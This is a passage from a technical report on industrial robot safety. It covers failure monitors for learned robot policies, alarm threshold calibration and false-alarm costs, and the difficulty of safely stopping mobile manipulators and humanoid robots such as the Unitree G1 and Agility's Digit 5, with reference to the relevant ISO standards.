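| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
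| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule catches every failure almost immediately, but it does so by flagging nearly every run.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure monitor for vision-language-action models. The monitor must also work on tasks that were not in its training data. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, estimates the chance of failure from the activations in the model's last layer. The trials on a real robot used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. Each round of training left out three tasks.

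The results use ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. The better version of the monitor averaged 78% on unseen simulated tasks, but no method exceeded 64% on unseen tasks with the real arm. In the examples shown from the real trials, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

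Simulated tests can make a monitor look better than it is, because failed runs usually continue until the time limit while successful ones end early. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), all 262 simulated failures ran out of time, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated them perfectly from the successes. When the researchers restricted the comparison to the early part of each run, the ROC-AUC of a monitor based on lack of progress fell from 97.9% to 63.7%. The *SAFE* tests avoided this problem by comparing all simulated LIBERO runs of a task at the same moment.

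A monitor can also work without access to the policy. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Siemens that uses only camera images and the task instruction to estimate which phase the robot has reached and whether it has failed. In 40 real trials, two arms picked up reels, passed them from one to the other and packed them. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 40 trials, the true rate of false triggers could still be about 7%. The monitor was trained on labelled examples of the same task, so the result is better evidence that it would work on a stable production line than that it would work with new goods.

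Other real trials are even smaller. On a task with a stove, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 8 successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That is enough time to halt an arm, but it leaves a person little time to work out what is wrong.

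A monitor must also run quickly enough to keep up with the robot. One method samples 256 possible movement sequences at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous plan. In tests by Xu and colleagues it took 1.45 seconds per step, during which a robot sending ten commands a second would send 14. Their own score took about 40 milliseconds, and the *SAFE* monitor adds less than one. *ReAP* (2026) reports about 14 milliseconds for a monitor that predicts the risk of a proposed action. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combining quick checks of consistency with checks of task progress gives earlier and more reliable warnings than either alone.

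### Setting the alarm threshold

FAIL-Detect, SAFE and FIPER all use conformal calibration to turn a warning score into an alarm. In the simplest form of this method, engineers collect 99 successful runs and note the highest warning score in each. For a false-alarm target of 5%, they sort these scores and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between or after the 99 sorted scores. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

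With n successful runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With any one set, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 1.7% to 10%. Small sets can't support strict targets. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each of their real tasks, so the lowest rate this method could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%. Their mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the sensitive threshold that produced the 91% detection rate.

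The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A random score with the same threshold rule would also meet the guarantee, because it would flag 5% of successful runs, but it would flag only 5% of failures too.

The guarantee also does not hold if conditions change after calibration. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel or replaced it with one of a different colour, thresholds calibrated under normal conditions sometimes flagged almost every successful run. They point out that many of those runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. New thresholds for each condition worked better, but required collecting successful runs under that condition first. The *SAFE* monitor exceeded its false-alarm target on three of five benchmarks when it was applied to new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built the same type of monitor with a false-alarm target of 5%, but it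 flagged 26.5% of successful runs in the final test.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to a monitor's training and calibration data to prepare it for such changes. This improved failure detection for two policies on a real arm, but the monitor was still weak. For one policy, it scored 0.54 on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

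### Why most alarms can be false

Failures should be much rarer in a working cell than in these experiments. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 picks and 100 fail. A monitor that catches 95% of failures and flags 2% of successful picks would raise 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

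At one pick every ten seconds, the robot makes 100,000 picks in under 12 days, and staff receive an alarm about every eight minutes. Operators may start clearing these alarms without looking, as with false alarms about leaking parcels, and a supervisor may raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. If every alarm stops the arm until someone walks in to check, the extra entries can also raise the grade that the gate stop must meet.

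Making the monitor more sensitive would hardly help, since catching all 100 failures would add only five true alarms. If the monitor instead flagged 0.1% of successful picks, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct.

### Slowing, retrying, asking and stopping

The false-alarm rate that a factory can accept depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot at many points in a run and restarting from those points with different responses, 128,340 times in all. They counted the cost of resetting the scene as 1 and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1. Stopping and resetting after every alarm saves money only if the share of successful runs that the monitor flags is below

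f* = p/(1 − p) × d s/(Δ + C)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and s is the time saved by ending a failed run early. Δ is the net time lost to an unnecessary reset, and C is the average time needed to complete the task afterwards.

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered LIBERO tasks, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor based on lack of progress caught 87.9% of the failures and saved 0.09 on each. With Δ = 0.94 and C = 0.30, the break-even false-alarm rate f* is about 1%. The monitor flagged 7.25% of successful runs, so its false alarms lost more than its detections saved. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even only if it flagged no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

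These limits are so low because a failed run in the simulation only wastes time. If each failure also broke goods worth as much as one reset unless an alarm stopped the robot in time, the same calculation would give a limit of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. A factory that handles glass can therefore accept many more false alarms than one that handles soft bags.

False alarms are also easier to accept when the robot's response is less disruptive. In one set of simulations, the robot paused, lowered and opened its gripper if necessary, backed away and let the policy try again. The added burden of the alarms was 3.1 to 13.4 times smaller than with a full reset. Even so, the retry showed no clear benefit over ignoring the alarms in the main tests, partly because the alarms came too late. Retrying at some point in the run could have rescued 33 of 66 failures, but the last chance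 typically came around step 64 of 220, and the monitor's average alarm came at step 133.

In a parcel cell, a robot with a graded response could first slow down and take another picture. If that picture looks normal, the robot continues. Otherwise, it puts the parcel down and retries, then sends an image to a person outside the fence, and stops if nobody answers or the problem looks dangerous. Suppose the second picture dismisses 90% of the false alarms in the earlier example, but also 10% of the true ones. About 200 false and 86 true alarms remain, or roughly one an hour, and 30% of them are correct. The benefit would be smaller if the same glare spoiled both pictures.

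This gradual approach suits cases where a pick might fail. If a person crosses a light curtain, however, the robot needs to make a protective stop immediately, without first taking a second picture or retrying the pick.

### Logs, near misses and workers' reports

No detector catches every problem, and some problems show up only over many runs. For example, a robot might succeed slightly less often each week as a suction cup wears out. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends tracking each task's success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning when the rate falls by 5% and a critical alert when it falls by 10%.

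A window of 100 picks is short enough for chance to cause false warnings. If a robot normally succeeds in 95% of picks, chance alone will lower the rate to 90% or less in nearly 3% of such windows. At one pick every ten seconds, that means two or three false warnings a day, even if the windows don't overlap. Chance would almost never lower the rate that far over 1,000 picks, but a window of that length takes almost three hours to fill.

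Success rates also miss rough handling. *SafeManip* (2026) describes a monitor that checks robot runs against written safety rules. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor found violations in 0.73% of checked instances in human demonstrations and 6.6% of those in runs by learned policies. The violations in human demonstrations included clipping fixtures and setting objects down hard. After finding dented cans, for example, an engineer could apply a new rule to old logs to learn when the problem began.

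Detecting unplanned behaviour requires logging more than successes and stops. The log should include what an accident investigator would need, such as the images, the policy version and the gate openings, as well as any corrections by a safety filter. Comparing these records can reveal problems that no single record shows. For example, if a robot drops 20 parcels inside its fence during a shift and somebody clears them away, but the log shows no gate openings, someone may have bypassed the gate switch.

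Logs are less useful for counting missed failures. In the example of 100,000 picks, the monitor misses five failures among nearly 98,000 picks without an alarm. A reviewer who chose recordings of these picks at random would watch almost 20,000 for every failure found. Staff can find missed failures much faster through damaged parcels and customer complaints, if they can match each parcel to its recording.

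A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't, such as an arm that stops a few centimetres from a worker's head. Near misses usually happen more often than injuries, so a change in their rate after an update may show up within days. Reviewers need to ask why the person was there as well as why the arm moved. If people keep reaching into the cell to straighten bags, moving the bag feeder may do more for safety than retraining the policy.

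Workers notice things that no sensor records, such as a new noise, an awkward reach or a colleague who props the gate open. A report like the complaint made at Dundee two days before Ronald Adams died is useful only if someone with the authority to stop the machine reads it before the next shift. Fewer reports don't prove that a cell has become safer, because workers may stop reporting if they are blamed for lost production or never hear what happened to their last report.

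## Mobile and legged robots for which stopping can be dangerous

Almost every protection described so far ends by stopping the robot. Stopping is normally safe for an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes hold the joints without power or software, but an arm that stops while pressing someone against a conveyor keeps that person trapped. A mobile robot can tip over if it brakes hard, or stop where it blocks an escape route, and a two-legged robot falls if someone cuts its power.

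### An arm on a moving base

A mobile manipulator is an arm on a driven base, which might fetch bins from several shelves. When the base brakes, the mass above it tends to keep moving and can tip the robot over its front wheels. This happens if the deceleration exceeds

a_max = g x / h

where g is 9.81 m/s², x is the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to its front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass above the floor.

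Suppose the base weighs 100 kg, and its centre of mass is 30 cm high and 35 cm behind the front wheels. The arm and its load weigh another 50 kg. If the arm is folded so that this weight is over the middle of the base at a height of 80 cm, the robot can brake at up to 7.4 m/s² without tipping. If the arm holds the weight 60 cm further forward and 1.6 m above the floor, the limit drops to 2.0 m/s². Brakes set for 2.5 m/s² could then tip the robot towards the person it was stopping to avoid.

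The integrator can avoid this by keeping the arm folded while the base drives. A safety function should enforce that rule, because a learned policy that controls both the base and the arm may save time by raising the load while the base is moving.

The speeds of the base and the arm also add. If the base drives at 1.5 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 1 m/s, the gripper approaches a person at 2.5 m/s. With the reaction time and braking rate of the earlier UR10e example, the separation distance is 3.7 m, compared with 1.48 m for the arm alone. A scanner near the floor measures the distance from the base, so the integrator has to allow for how far the gripper sticks out in front of the base.

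Unlike a fixed arm, which always stops inside its cell, a mobile robot may stop in front of a fire door. A fleet that halts when the fire alarm sounds could block several aisles. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots instead of assuming that one kind of stop suits every situation. For example, a robot might brake at once for a person in its path but drive slowly to a marked bay when it receives a fire alarm. Driving to the bay requires working drives and navigation, so the robot also needs a fallback in case either fails.

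### Standards for robots that move around

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automatic forklifts, and the systems they belong to. It addresses topics including braking, the areas where the trucks drive and the detection of people. The final draft from 2023, listed in iTeh Standards' *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification*, has no requirements for trailers towed behind a truck.

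The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1, published in 2020, describes the basic hazards of these robots and sets requirements to eliminate or reduce them, according to StandICT.eu's *Industrial Mobile Robots*. Part 1 distinguishes between a mobile platform on its own, a platform with an attachment such as a conveyor, and a platform with an arm. Part 2, from 2023, covers integrating the robots into a workplace.

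An integrator who mounts an arm on a vehicle therefore needs to apply ISO 10218 to the arm and ISO 3691-4 or R15.08 to the vehicle. The integrator also has to assess hazards that exist only when the two are combined, such as tipping under a raised load. If a scanner on the vehicle has to stop both the wheels and the arm, the safety function includes both stopping circuits, and their failure rates add.

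ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* (ISO 26058-1), still a working draft, excludes industrial trucks and robots that have to balance.

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots in industrial settings. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not address industrial sites. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

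ISO lists ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means that consultation on the draft has begun. Part 1 covers only the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration. Part 1 applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a humanoid dancing in a shopping centre. It also does not cover a humanoid whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by a remote operator.

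ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work on the standard was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, and Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* also gives mid-2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Until these projects finish, companies have to adapt standards written for machines that stay upright without power.

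### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

A walking robot has to put a foot in the right place before it can stand still. In a simple model, the robot is a mass that moves at speed v and constant height h towards the foot it has just put down. While the mass is a distance x behind that foot, it slows down at a rate of gx/h. Coming to rest directly above the foot takes gx²/(2h) of energy per kilogram. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy, v²/2, gives

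x = v √(h/g)

Here x is how far ahead the robot has to place its foot to stop in one step. If h is 70 cm, x is 27 cm at 1 m/s and 80 cm at 3 m/s. A leg would have to be more than a metre long to reach 80 cm ahead from that height, so the robot needs several steps to slow down from 3 m/s. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot also has to finish that step first.

A falling robot can seriously injure someone. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that Agility's new warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall. If a robot of this size toppled like a rigid rod, its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s. The fall would release about 1,100 joules, more than 100 times the kinetic energy that the 10 kg robot in the earlier example has when it touches a free hand at its speed limit.

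Conventional machine safety relies on a safe state that lasts without power or computation. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which lasts only as long as the balancing software, sensors and motors keep working. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Stopping too abruptly can also knock the robot off balance.

### A humanoid cell with an outside safety controller

In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a humanoid robot to find out how much of it existing standards could cover. The robot, a Unitree G1, picked up a one-inch cube, walked to another station along a conveyor and put it down. The cell measured about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of its perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

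The light curtain and an emergency-stop button were wired to a safety controller outside the robot. The safety controller sent its commands over a wireless network using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks messages so the receiver can detect missing or corrupted ones. When a software controller on the robot's ordinary onboard computer received a stop command, it commanded the walking policy to stand still. The robot also had to stand still if valid messages stopped arriving. It could not resume work until a person reset the system.

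The table shows how long each stage took. Some of the values are measurements, and others come from data sheets or settings.

| Stage | Time | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless network delivers the command | 30–39 ms | Measured |
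| Longest permitted gap between valid messages | 192 ms | Settings |
| Robot's controller receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured from video |

Adding the longest times gives 1.12 s with the measured network delay, which matches the team's worst case of about 1.1 s. But the robot may wait up to 192 ms before it treats a missing message as a fault. Using that wait instead of the measured delay brings the total to 1.27 s. The robot's own stop accounts for most of the time in both cases.

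The team calculated the distance from the light curtain to the hazard with the formula

S = K T + C

where K is the person's assumed speed, T is the total stopping time and C is the intrusion distance. They give no resulting distance, but their values allow an estimate. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the person covers 1.79 m in 1.12 s, or 2.04 m in 1.27 s. A curtain that detects objects down to 30 mm thick adds another 13 cm.

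A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could increase the distance by up to about half a metre, bringing the total to around 2.5 m in a cell only 3 m long. The curtain therefore has to stand well outside the robot's working area, or the robot has to stay far from the open side and walk slowly. The formula also assumes that the robot ends up standing, but it can reach further if it topples towards the curtain.

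The team cut communication with the robot in four ways, such as by switching off the wireless access point, and ran three trials of each. The robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all 12 trials, but the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The team still has to test false stops and measure a full set of stopping distances.

Ding and colleagues concluded that established methods can evaluate everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but they could not certify the robot's response to it. In the humanoid cell, the wireless receiver, an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing policy replace the two contactors of the Siemens reference design. No probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) exists for that part, so the complete stop function has no Performance Level. Measuring how quickly the robot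 stops when everything works can't supply the missing PFH, because it doesn't show how often the robot fails to stop.

A safety-rated computer on the robot would make the receiver easier to certify, but the command would still pass to the balancing policy. The team tentatively compares the robot's response to a category 1 stop, although the motors stay powered afterwards to keep the robot upright, as in a category 2 stop.

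### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

A monitor could warn that the robot is about to enter a position from which it can't stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained one for a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it. If someone triggers a stop, a fixed fallback controller brings the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a set position. The monitor estimates

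V(x) = P(the robot reaches the standing pose safely, if the stop begins in state x)

where x describes the robot's current posture, movement and surroundings. Reaching the pose safely means reaching it within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint beyond its limit.

The team recorded the robot at work, recreated moments from the recordings in simulation and triggered the fallback controller from each one. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled that moment unsafe. They then trained a neural network on the labels. Most moments were easy to classify, so in later rounds the team collected more examples from the parts of the task where the network had made mistakes.

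This selective sampling reduced the amount of data the monitor needed. With 7,339 selected examples, it correctly identified 87.9% of unsafe moments and 94.3% of safe ones in simulation. With a similar number of evenly spaced examples, it identified only 78.3% of unsafe moments, and it needed 12,564 to reach 89.2%.

On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. The labels used to score it still came from simulated stops. In the simulated tests, unsafe moments usually involved the arms hitting something while the legs stood still, so the results are weaker evidence about falls. When the simulated floor had more friction than in training, the share of unsafe moments identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

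The strictest setting tested in simulation identified 99.38% of unsafe moments, but only 62.05% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2. IEC 61508 defines SIL 2 as a failure probability of 0.1% to 1% per demand, but only for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, it requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

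Suppose a robot has to stop once an hour and 30% of its states are unsafe for stopping, about the same share as in the simulated tests. If the monitor misses 0.62% of those unsafe states, the robot will begin a stop in an unrecognised unsafe state about once every 540 hours. That rate is nearly 2,000 times the SIL 2 limit, although not every such stop would hurt someone. The 0.62% miss rate is an average over one set of tests, and it could rise on a floor with more grip. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that the monitor can reduce the remaining risk but doesn't provide a certifiable argument by itself.

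A monitor also needs a response for when the robot can no longer stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy and two networks that predict whether it will succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both networks have predicted success in each of the last five checks, which cover a tenth of a second. Otherwise, it switches its joints to damping, so that they resist movement as the robot sinks or falls.

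The stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions taken from recorded human movements. In a separate test with movements like those in training, the two networks approved 31 of the 797 stops that would fail and rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would succeed. The robot would therefore go down in about 14% of stops, compared with 5% if it always tried to stay upright. This trade-off makes sense only if a damped fall does much less harm than a failed attempt to stand. On the recorded human movements, which were less like the training movements, the two networks together approved 18.5% of the stops that would fail.

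Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a physical G1. The stop failed in 5 of 90 trials on the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. However, the team didn't record the robot's pose and instead inferred the failures from the two networks' outputs, so these trials are weak evidence that the networks' predictions were correct.

### Cages, wheels, controlled falls and sitting down

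The most common way to protect people from a working humanoid is still to keep them out of its space. Mint reports that Agility's robots carry baskets to a conveyor inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, and that they are not equipped to detect people nearby. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes barriers about waist high. A tall robot could topple over such a barrier, so people need to stay at least the robot's height away unless a wall strong enough to stop its fall separates them.

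A wheeled base avoids most of the balancing problem. Dexmate, a Californian robot maker, puts the battery and electronics in its robot's base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall". A low centre of mass means a small h in the tipping formula, so the robot can brake harder without tipping. But the robot's long arms can reach items on warehouse racks, and holding a heavy item high and far forward reduces how hard it can safely brake.

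Neura Robotics, a German company, uses a controlled collapse for its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. According to the company's founder, the robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a failed knee joint. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This reduces the area in which it could hit someone, but a person standing right beside it could still be hurt.

Another approach is to keep the motors powered until the robot reaches a stable stance. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise online) describes an emergency stop that works this way on an earlier version of Digit. The stop prevents a fall when the balancing system works, but not when the battery is dead or that system has failed.

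Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026 according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), can also sit down. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or stops when it detects someone at a distance, and may sit if they come very close. A separate safety controller triggers these responses. If the seated robot is stable without power, sitting restores a safe state like that of a fixed arm. The robot still has to balance while it sits down, so sitting down needs the same evidence as an upright stop.

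Agility intends Digit 5 to share space with people, but customers can't use it that way yet. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027, according to techAU. The company's chief technology officer describes the robot's computing hardware as part of a safety case that Agility is still building. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, l'umanoide Agility che lavora senza recinzioni* repeats the company's claim that the robot passed an independent assessment on a customer's production line, and that the assessment was aligned with OSHA's safety standards. OSHA has no standard specific to robots, so this claim doesn't show what grade the protective stop meets.

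Agility also says that earlier models have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, this would show only that the failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound well above the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. Hours worked behind a barrier also provide little evidence about how a new model will respond to people beside it.

People will have to enter a humanoid's space for repairs even if no one shares that space with it during production. Locking out its power would make a standing robot fall, so they have to seat it or hang it from a frame first. If a fault has left it standing and unable to sit, someone has to support it from outside the area where it could fall.
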